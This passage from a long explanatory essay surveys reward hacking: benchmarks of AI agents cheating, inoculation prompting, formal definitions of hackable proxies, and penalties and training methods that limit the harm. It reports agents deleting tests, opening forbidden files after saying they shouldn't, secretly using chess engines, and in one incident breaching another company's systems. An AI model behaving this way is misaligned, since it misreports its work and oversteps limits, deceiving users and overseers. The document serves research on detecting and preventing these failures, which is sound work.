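Plainer instructions reduced gaming, though not everywhere. When the researchers told models to skip any assignment they couldn't do, gaming in the data-entry task fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. Similar permission to give up helped less on the other coding tasks. Forbidding the particular trick lowered the overall rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated false sales but had less effect on the programs with the faulty test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that a real user wouldn't know which trick to forbid. BCOOLER's engineers had the same problem when they tried to list everything that might go wrong in a cooling plant.

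One could object that a model told to pass all the tests has done as it was told if it passes them. The researchers admit that some of their tasks may be ambiguous, but reply that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, so the intended behaviour can't have been very hard to work out.

### CheatBench

CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, tests newer models on ten kinds of work. Each assignment implies that the agent should do its own work, and the files usually contain a clue to material it shouldn't use. In the biology task, the agent designs a protein that binds to a given target so that a manager can assess the agent's ability. A leftover log gives the location of a colleague's designs that passed. The agent may read the log, but opening the colleague's file counts as cheating.

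Averaged over the ten categories, the rates ran from 11.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came to 47 percent and its GPT-6 Sol to 72. (One category, sycophancy, contributes a score for how far the agent bends its forecasts towards the user's opinion, not a rate of cheating.)

These numbers are high partly because honest work cannot succeed in several of the tasks. The protein checker accepts only the planted designs, the checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces, and the writing grader reports a tie only if the text nearly matches a rival candidate's. The rates therefore describe what agents do after repeated failure when a shortcut is available, and shouldn't be read as the share of ordinary jobs on which they cheat. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the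 shortcuts they had planted.

They also added a one-line reminder to the tasks for four of the agents.

| Wording of the task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| With "submit your own work" | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| With "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

A reminder almost ended the cheating in one model and slightly increased it in another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a similarly odd result. The reward-hacking rate was 80 percent with the original wording and 95 percent with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

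Small changes in wording can matter even when they don't mention honesty. In a chess test by another researcher, the prompt asked agents to show that they could beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, to ask about chess ability "with other players". The share of games in which GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess program fell from 90 to 15 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 30 percent to zero, with twenty games in each condition. The software around the model also matters. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42 percent of cases in its maker's own program and 97 percent in a general-purpose one.

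Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than three newer ones on matched tasks. They found fewer of the planted clues and were less likely to act on those they found. This is consistent with reinforcement learning making the problem worse, but the newer models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that. Phan and colleagues also cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, breached another company's systems.

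### Cheating when nobody is giving a reward

Byrnes objects to calling any of this reward hacking. To him, the term means getting a high reward in training through a strategy that whoever set up the reward didn't want. When a model works for a user, there is normally no reward. It may have cheated to earn reward during training, which would be reward hacking, but he says outsiders don't know whether it did. He suggests that the developers' checks may instead have been impossible to cheat but still pushed the model towards getting results by any means, which later led it to lie and cheat. That would be closer to goal misgeneralisation, because the reward would have been correct.

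He doesn't think "specification gaming" fits either, because the term describes meeting the letter of a request while missing its purpose. If a user asks a model to debug some code without cheating, and it deletes the failing test, it has done the opposite of what the request said. He would rather call that lying and cheating.

One reply to Byrnes was to keep both terms, using "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for tasks set in a prompt. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do much the same. Their definition requires some evaluation that scores the unwanted action highly, and each of their tasks contains one. Byrnes's complaint is stronger for everyday use, where the user is often the only judge and didn't want the test deleted.

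Others regard the cheating as a habit left over from training with flawed rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that handled only the test cases partly because training had rewarded it for doing so. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes agents that tried to read the answers to a coding contest from their computer, although no answers were there. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled it. An agent gains nothing by searching for answers that don't exist, so a habit is a plausible explanation.

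The clearest example of a leftover habit is harmless. MIRI recounts that an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained on those scores learned to mention these creatures. OpenAI then used some of the outputs to train further models, and several ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what a developer should fix. Better checks should reduce cheating if it is a habit that comes from faulty checks, but even a perfect check would leave the problem in place if Byrnes's alternative is right. The four before-and-after pairs can't settle this, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading models' training runs and couldn't see whether those runs had rewarded actual cheating.

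### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

A system given a goal in words may not understand it, or may understand it and do something else. The original chess prompt is an example of the first problem, since an agent asked to do something impossible might reasonably be unsure what the person wanted.

Much of the evidence is of this latter sort. METR found that models showed awareness that users did not intend their behaviour, and disowned cheating when asked about it. In the clearest case in CheatBench, from the protein task, Claude Opus 5 located the colleague's file after the checker had rejected seven of its designs. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file in the next step. A clearer instruction could hardly have added to what it had just written. Agents in general cheated more often in runs where they said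 the task might be testing their honesty (74.6 percent) than in other runs (62.3 percent), although an agent that has found the bait also has more reason to be suspicious.

The two failures partly overlap. "Don't cheat!" contains almost no information about the task, yet it cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 47 to 3 percent. Perhaps the agent had not taken the unstated rule seriously until someone stated it, which would fall somewhere between ignorance and disregard.

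Barnett and his critics at MIRI had the same distinction in mind when they argued about human values. It also limits the comparison with a cooling plant, because BCOOLER had no understanding of a well-run building beyond its formula and constraints, so it could not understand what was wanted and still do something else. It is much easier to convey a goal to a language model, but the model may understand the goal and not pursue it, a problem that was hard to see in systems that couldn't be told anything. The view that language changed nothing is still too strong, because a sentence can also change what a model learns from a bad reward.

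### Asking for the fault during training

In 2025 two groups arrived independently at a remedy that sounds like a mistake, which is to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe it for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed pairs of requests and answers:

1. Start with training answers that contain both something useful and a fault, such as programs that pass the given test by hard-coding its answer.
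2. Leave the answers alone, but add an instruction to each request that asks for the fault.
3. Train as usual.
4. Remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

They tried this on a small model, Qwen 2 7B, training it on programs that all cheated by hard-coding. Four versions of the added instructions said in different words that only the given test mattered. With two of them, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, although it had seen no honest examples. It had presumably learned how to format and write code while treating hard-coding as something to do on request. Irrelevant instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse.

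Another of their experiments resembles the maze with the cheese in the corner. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always got high marks, then tested it on reviews where the pattern was reversed. Stating the pattern in the training request recovered most of the lost accuracy. Langosco and colleagues could not tell their maze agent that the cheese would not always be in the corner.

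In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capitals. When each training request said that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered later questions in English, often in capitals.

They think this works because the instruction makes the fault unsurprising. Fine-tuning reduces a loss,

loss = −log P(answer | request)

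where P is the probability that the model gives to the training answer. An answer that the model considers 1 percent likely has a loss of 4.6, while one it considers 90 percent likely has a loss of 0.1. If the instruction has already made Spanish likely, there is little left to correct, and so little pressure to change how the model behaves in general.

Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. The more strongly an instruction brought out the fault before training, the better it usually worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. The fifth case fits the explanation poorly, because none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen model cheat, yet they still protected it.

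The method has practical limits too. Developers need to know the fault in advance to describe it. The effect of wording is also hard to predict. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

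### Later tests

Inoculation is harder in reinforcement learning than with fixed examples, because the model produces its own attempts and a request to cheat may simply produce more cheating. The results are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses number puzzles with a test file that the model can alter, two Qwen models exploited the loophole nearly every time when the extra sentence was present and almost never once it was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculation reduced cheating "only partially and inconsistently". A strong KL penalty suppressed the cheating in that study, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of its level before training. Byrnes predicts this trade-off for any agent that gets its skill from reinforcement learning.

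A more serious doubt is whether inoculation removes the fault. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that become broadly malicious after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Inoculated models seemed fine on the usual test questions, but the bad behaviour came back when the test prompt resembled the training instruction.

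In one experiment, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Hitler, and the inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. With inoculation they almost never did, but the rate rose to nearly 100 percent when the researchers restored the instruction. The rate was also substantial when the models were given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculating sentence worked better, and the persona returned only under prompts very close to that sentence.

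Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, which is closer to what happens in reinforcement learning, reduced misbehaviour. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the model trained this way misbehaved in 11.6 percent of replies when given the original instruction, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. The self-trained model did not misbehave when given harmless variants of the instruction. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B in a related experiment.

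The size of the problem varies a lot. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of these experiments and got only 3 bad replies out of 721 under a harmless prompt, about as few as Dubiński and colleagues had reported for that model and data. The size seems to depend on how similar a prompt is to the training instruction inside the network. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts which revive more of the behaviour also produce internal states closer to those of the training instruction.

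### A flag in place of a sentence

A valve controller can't read an instruction to cheat, but it could have an extra input, a flag set to 1 in some training episodes and to 0 in use. Experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that the flag doesn't have to describe cheating, but the network must already connect it with cheating. A meaningless string of characters did not inoculate their model. In another experiment, they first taught a model to answer in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. An instruction that relied on these invented associations inoculated the model after that training but not before.

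*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) extends the idea to made-up tokens. After later training on risky advice, one model that had learned such tokens misbehaved in 21 percent of cases on similar questions, compared with 49 percent without the tokens. On unfamiliar questions, the rates were 17 percent with the tokens and 41 percent without them. An ordinary inoculating sentence still worked better than the tokens on the similar questions.

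Osei's cleaning robot illustrates how this might work without words. Suppose that in most training episodes the reward comes from the dirt sensor, which misses dirt under a rug, and that in a few it comes from a person who lifts the rug and looks. A flag tells the robot which kind of episode it is in. The robot could learn that covering dirt is rewarded only in the sensor episodes, and engineers could then run it permanently with the flag set to "inspected". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes similar labels for language models, so that a model trained mostly under weak evaluation might behave as it would under a stronger one. Its experiments are deliberately small and, like the others here, used language models, so it is a guess that the method would carry over to a controller.

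Even if flagging bad episodes worked, it would often be unnecessary. Engineers must know about a loophole to label the bad episodes, and once they know about it, they can usually close it. Ali and colleagues didn't need a flag for the closed-valve bonus because they could set the bonus to zero. A flag would be more useful where a better measurement exists but is impractical to take every time, such as lifting the rug.

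Flagging episodes could also go wrong in the way inoculating sentences do. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no bad answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were bad. If most of a controller's flagged episodes came from heatwaves, a heatwave might bring back the flagged behaviour even with the flag at zero.

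## What happens when an almost correct reward is optimised, and how the damage is limited

A reward that has passed every test may still contain a loophole that no agent has found. Researchers have worked out when this can happen and measured it in simulations of road traffic, epidemics and diabetes. They have also proposed safeguards, most of which don't require knowing the loophole in advance.

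### A definition that almost every proxy fails

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. They compare a proxy with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Write J(π) for the return that a policy π can expect. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

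A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Leaving rooms out is safe here only if together they matter no more to the owner than any single room that is counted.

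A proxy is unhackable if it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if it is equivalent to the true reward, meaning it ranks all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that every other proxy is hackable if the agent can choose from all policies.

Suppose the true reward subtracts one point per unit of discomfort and one per unit of energy, while the proxy subtracts the same for discomfort but 1.1 points per unit of energy. A change that saves one unit of energy and adds 1.05 units of discomfort raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true reward by 0.05. An agent that can adjust its behaviour in small enough steps can find a trade like this whenever the ratio between the two penalties differs between the proxy and the true reward.

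The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that does not depend on the earlier history. The set of policies must also contain an open set, which roughly means that from some policy the agent can shift its action probabilities slightly in any direction. The theorem still applies when the set is limited to policies with nearly the best proxy score, or to policies that almost always take the same action in the same situation.

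For any finite list of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. Controllers that always respond to the same readings with the same action form a finite list if the possible readings and actions are finite. But the result shows only that such a proxy exists, and an engineer still has no easy way to tell whether a particular formula is one.

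The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It makes no distinction between a loss of 0.05 points and a flooded basement. It also counts policies that no agent would find, such as a dishwashing robot that ignores the dishes and solves climate change. They write that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that developers have so far usually managed to avoid hacking. So the theorem shows that a proxy alone can't generally guarantee safety, but not how much harm a given proxy will do. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to restrict the agent's policies, limit how hard it optimizes, or use something other than a reward.

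*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also starts from a true reward that is too complex to write down exactly. In its model, a reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it, and the proxy is statistically independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. This independence assumption fits a designer who writes the formula before seeing the plant. It fails when engineers watch their agent and then revise the formula, because each revision fits the formula to that plant. The model therefore describes first drafts, and agents deployed in new environments, better than it describes a formula that has been revised for years.

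### Three ways to run a cooling plant

Suppose an agent runs a cooling plant, and its proxy reward favours a low reading on one thermometer and low energy use. The agent can choose between three policies. Policy A is the existing controller. Policy B runs the chillers on a better schedule. Policy C blows a little cold air at the thermometer and leaves the rest of the room hot. The numbers in this example are invented.

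| Policy | Proxy score | True score | Distance from A | Proxy − 1 × distance | Proxy − 2 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Engineers who have seen only policies A and B would think the proxy is perfect, because it matches the true score on both. It is unhackable on those two policies. Once the agent can also find C, the same formula becomes hackable, because moving from B to C raises the proxy from 10 to 60 and lowers the true score from 10 to 0.

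The last two columns subtract a penalty for departing from known behaviour, here policy A. With a weight of 1 on the distance, the agent still picks C over B, by 30 to 9. With a weight of 2 it picks B, as it would with any weight between about 1.7 and 5. Above 5, the penalty for even the harmless step from A to B is larger than the gain in reward, so the agent never improves on the existing controller. Engineers who don't know about C can't calculate the lower limit, so in practice they have to estimate how far to trust their proxy.

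### Sudden drops in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when agents become more capable but the reward stays the same. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, glucose control for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some used a different quantity from the one that mattered, and some measured the right quantity in only part of the relevant area. They trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

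With five of the nine proxies, the more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a few cars joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The true reward was based on commute time and the proxy on average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the slip road instead of merging. This let the motorway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed, but the stopped cars never completed their commutes.

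In the epidemic task, the agent tightened or relaxed social distancing rules. The proxy covered health and the economy but omitted political damage. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This scored worse on the true reward, because the public would face strict rules while seeing few signs of illness.

Like a cooling controller, the glucose agent acted on sensor readings, choosing an insulin dose every five minutes. Its proxy was the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Even though one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin at the researchers' prices, the larger networks' treatment was still more expensive. The true reward declined without an abrupt drop.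 This is an odd example of failure, since the patient ends up healthier but poorer, and many people would call the health measure the true reward.

The traffic result is more worrying for an engineer because the smaller networks' behaviour gave little warning of what the larger ones would do. Extrapolating from earlier agents would not have revealed the problem. Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have helped much either, since in most of the environments the two were still positively correlated after training, even where hacking had occurred.

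Capability gains other than larger networks also lowered the true reward. Longer training did so in Riverraid, as did finer control of acceleration in the traffic task. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic agent better information, lowered it slightly. Similarly, installing better sensors in a plant could expose a flaw in a reward formula that had worked for years.

The other four proxies did not cause this harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive and not shooting, and larger networks flew so much better that they also scored more points in the game. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary reward formulas fail.

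They also tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compare an unknown policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that people have checked and found acceptable. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gets 50 percent. One detector scored 89 percent on a traffic bottleneck but 45 percent on the epidemic. Another scored 88 percent on the epidemic but 57 percent on one of the merging tasks. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and an engineer with a new plant wouldn't know which one to use.

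### Paying to leave known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more careful version of the penalty in the cooling example. It starts with a base policy, a known way of behaving, and defines a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is more forgiving than that of Skalse and colleagues, because a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking unless it is worse than the base policy's.

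It also leads to a guarantee. For any policy that stays within what the base policy sometimes does,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation is r, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the frequencies of situations and actions differ between the new policy and the base policy.

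An engineer can't calculate the left side, since nobody has written down the true reward, but training can maximize the right side. The base policy scores zero on the right side, so the policy that maximizes it scores at least zero. That policy's true reward is therefore at least as high as the base policy's, though it may be no higher.

The formula also gives the weight the penalty should have, which is √(1 − r²) in units of the proxy's standard deviation. The weight is 0.44 when the correlation r is 0.9, and 0.87 when r is 0.5. To set it, an engineer needs an estimate of r, which requires at least some cases where someone has judged the true outcome.

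RLHF already uses a penalty of this kind, the KL penalty, but Laidlaw and colleagues change it in two ways. First, they replace KL with χ², which more heavily penalises time spent in situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose the new policy spends 10 percent of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 0.1 percent. That situation adds about 0.46 to the KL divergence and 9.9 to χ².

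The other change matters more for a controller. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the policies reach each situation, or each combination of situation and action. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step differs little from the base policy in any single dose, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty of the usual kind, based on action differences, can guarantee against such an outcome.

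The cooling plant could have the same problem. Policy C might need only a slightly different damper setting at each step. If the distance measured on actions alone were 3 rather than 30, the agent would prefer C to B at any weight below 25 and A to B at any weight above 5, so no weight would make it choose B.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in three of the simulated domains that Pan and colleagues used. In the glucose task they reversed the roles, so that health was the true reward and the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin. They also added a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs. Higher values are better, so −1 is better than −2.

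| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

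Every agent did much worse than the base policy without a penalty, but better than it with the χ² penalty. In traffic and glucose control, the penalized agent gained about 85 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task it gained only about 11 percent, because the base policy's behaviour was far from good behaviour and the penalty for departing from it prevented most of the benefit as well as the harm.

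These figures are favourable because each is for the best of several penalty weights, and only someone who knows the true reward can tell which weight was best. The new penalty worked over a wider range of weights than the old one, but it is harder to compute because it needs a second network, trained alongside the agent, to estimate how unusual each situation is.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses almost the same definition but changes the reward itself. It proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy its method repairs isn't hackable relative to a reference policy, so an agent that fully optimizes the repaired proxy does at least as well as that policy. This better justifies the practice of watching an agent and correcting its reward formula, but someone still has to supply the feedback and the reference policy.

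### Stopping before the score is as high as it can go

An engineer can also leave the reward alone and optimize it less. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study when to stop training. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their version, training on a proxy reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it.

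This pattern appeared in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 experiments with small artificial environments and randomly generated rewards. Because the rewards were not chosen for their flaws, this is a fairer estimate of how often the pattern occurs than Pan's five out of nine, but it applies only to random rewards in small environments.

Geometry can explain why training on a proxy reward may first raise the true reward and then lower it. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which its return increases fastest. Training on the proxy pushes the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and has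 to slide along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

From this Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule. The engineer chooses an angle θ, the furthest that the true reward could plausibly lie from the proxy, and stops training when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin(θ) × the steepest possible gain

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once changes in behaviour bring less than half the gain of a move straight in the proxy's direction.

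In the cooling example, the step from A to B earns 5 points for one unit of distance. If C lies further along the same path, the step from B to C earns 50 points for 29 units, or about 1.7 per unit. Optimisation stops at B if the rule requires more than 1.7 but no more than 5 points per unit. The penalty weight has the same limits, because both methods set a minimum return on each step away from familiar behaviour.

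The rule prevented the decline in all of their experiments, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because training stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ might begin to fall, even though most would still rise. If the engineer chooses too small an angle, the rule no longer guarantees that a decline will be prevented, and the result can be as bad as with no safeguard. An expert who can judge some outcomes directly could help estimate the angle.

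The method doesn't need a trusted policy, because it starts from random behaviour. A plant controller would have to be trained this way in a simulator, because nobody would let it open and close real valves at random.

### The written reward as a clue

All of these methods take the formula as given and limit what the agent does with it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent treat the formula as evidence about what the designer wanted. This evidence is good for the conditions the designer had in mind and weak for any others.

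They assume that designers usually write rewards that produce good behaviour where they test them:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the resulting behaviour would score on the intended reward in the test conditions, and β is the designer's assumed skill. Inverting this with Bayes' rule gives the probability of each intended reward. The mushroom pickers reasoned similarly when they asked why a guide had chosen a particular message, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves compare this reasoning with language.

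In the paper's main example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot later meets lava. Because the tests contained no lava, a reward that penalises it would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot can't tell which of the two the designer meant, so it plans cautiously and goes round the lava. In another version, two sensors that matched during testing later give conflicting readings, and some squares register as grass on one and as the target on the other. A robot that follows the written reward literally drives to those squares, while the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors identify.

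Policy C also exploits a difference that didn't appear during testing. The air at the thermometer and the air in the room had the same temperature in every test, so a reward for either would have produced the same behaviour. If the agent gives each interpretation a probability of one half, C's expected score is 30, the average of 60 and 0, which still beats B's 10. Uncertainty therefore protects the room only if the agent is also averse to risk, for instance if it compares worst-case scores, which are 10 for B and 0 for C.

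Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method did much better in grid worlds than following the formula literally. However, a cautious agent avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to work out, for each candidate reward, how well it could have behaved in the tests. The researchers rely on approximations even in a grid world. The method doesn't need a trusted policy, but somebody has to record the conditions in which the engineers tested the reward.

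### Forbidding the trick

If engineers know the trick, they can forbid or penalize it directly. Osei did this with the cleaning robot that hid dirt under rugs. The new reward subtracted two points each time the robot covered dirt, and two more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The retrained robot never used a rug and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt to the bin. The original robot had earned the same sensor score without delivering any.

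Osei also proves a neat identity for this environment:

increase in the sensor's score = pieces delivered + pieces covered + pieces still carried at the end

Limiting the last two terms therefore guarantees a minimum number of deliveries for any given score. The retrained robot's figures are 3 = 2 + 0 + 1, so it must have finished while holding a piece of dirt. Osei, however, describes its behaviour as free of concealment and abandonment.

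The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. Half of the training examples in each batch came from recordings of an honest policy. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote those recordings, and the robot slid back towards its old results.

The identity holds because dirt in this grid world can leave the sensor's view in exactly three ways, and Osei knew them all. No such complete list exists for a building. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints and their weights, as BCOOLER's engineers found. A rule against blowing cold air at the thermometer would eliminate policy C, but someone would have to think of policy C first to write that rule.

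### Withholding credit for later effects

Some ways of exploiting a reward take several steps. Suppose an agent running a plant is rewarded for the energy it saves compared with the previous month. It could waste energy this month to make next month's savings look larger. No single action in that plan earns much, so an agent learns it only if training gives early actions credit for later rewards.

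*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", removes that credit. Training considers only the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. An agent trained this way can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as valuable at the time. Wasting energy now would lower its immediate reward, and a sensible overseer wouldn't approve. Karwowski and colleagues also found that short-sighted agents suffered less from Goodhart's law.

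The method doesn't stop tricks that earn reward immediately. The paper presents this as a deliberate tradeoff, since single-step hacking is easier to address. Policy C would be one of these tricks if the thermometer responded within a single step.

Another drawback is that the agent can't discover a long-term strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement for the same reason. A facility manager also couldn't approve every action of a controller that acts every five minutes, so engineers would have to train a model to do it. That model would be another proxy, and rewards learned from people have their own errors.

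### Finding a policy to trust

Laidlaw's penalty, Pan's detectors and the guarantee for repaired rewards all need a trusted baseline. Many systems trained on sensor data have one. A cooling plant has its old controller, traffic systems have human drivers, and diabetes treatment has established dosing rules.

Laidlaw's guarantee is hard to apply to an old controller, though, because it covers only policies that take only actions the base policy sometimes takes. A hand-written controller always takes the same action in a given situation, so any other action makes χ² infinite. Engineers could instead use records from several operators who made different choices. They could also compare only the situations that the policies reach, and ignore the actions. The guarantee then still holds if the reward doesn't depend on the action, but the hotel valve agent's reward includes a penalty for moving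 the valve.

Other systems, such as a robot built for a new task, have no baseline, so Byrnes's objection that mild optimization would leave an agent incapable applies fully to them.

Even a good baseline can help only if the agent's inputs show the difference between old and new behaviour. Osei's robot could tell a covered square from a clean one, although the sensor behind its reward could not. Policy C looks very unusual if a plant's records include damper positions and air flow. If the records contain only the thermometer reading, C looks the same as cooling the room well, whatever the penalty weight, and the engineers would do better to install a second thermometer.

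## Whether demonstrations, comparisons or goal states can replace a description

The operator records that give engineers a trusted baseline can also supply the goal. A controller can copy what the operators did, or try to infer from their behaviour what they wanted. Engineers can also ask people which of two recordings they prefer, or give the system a picture of the finished job. None of these methods requires a language interface or a formula for what "run well" means.

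### Copying what people did

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. Engineers record what a person does in many situations and train a network to predict the person's action from the situation. The system then takes whatever action the network predicts. It can pick up habits of the person's that nobody thought to mention, such as trying to finish a boat race.

A system that learns from demonstrations can also pick up the wrong reason for an action. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. It sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives the car itself, it doesn't start braking, because the light comes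 on only after the brake is pressed. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, has to rely on cues such as pedestrians, and drives well.

Both networks predict the recorded actions accurately, but the first fails once its own actions, rather than the driver's, determine its next input. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and the sign of it is that the copy performs worse when given more information. They induced it in several simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, networks given the previous action predicted new recordings better than networks without it, but played worse.

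They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that was given the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that wasn't. But when the networks drove, the one given past positions covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied a lot.

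The same mistake is easy to make with a cooling plant. If operators make a decision every five minutes and switch a chiller on or off four times a day, they leave it alone in 284 of 288 daily decisions. A controller that never switched the chiller would match 98.6 percent of the records, and an engineer who looked only at that percentage would think it worked well.

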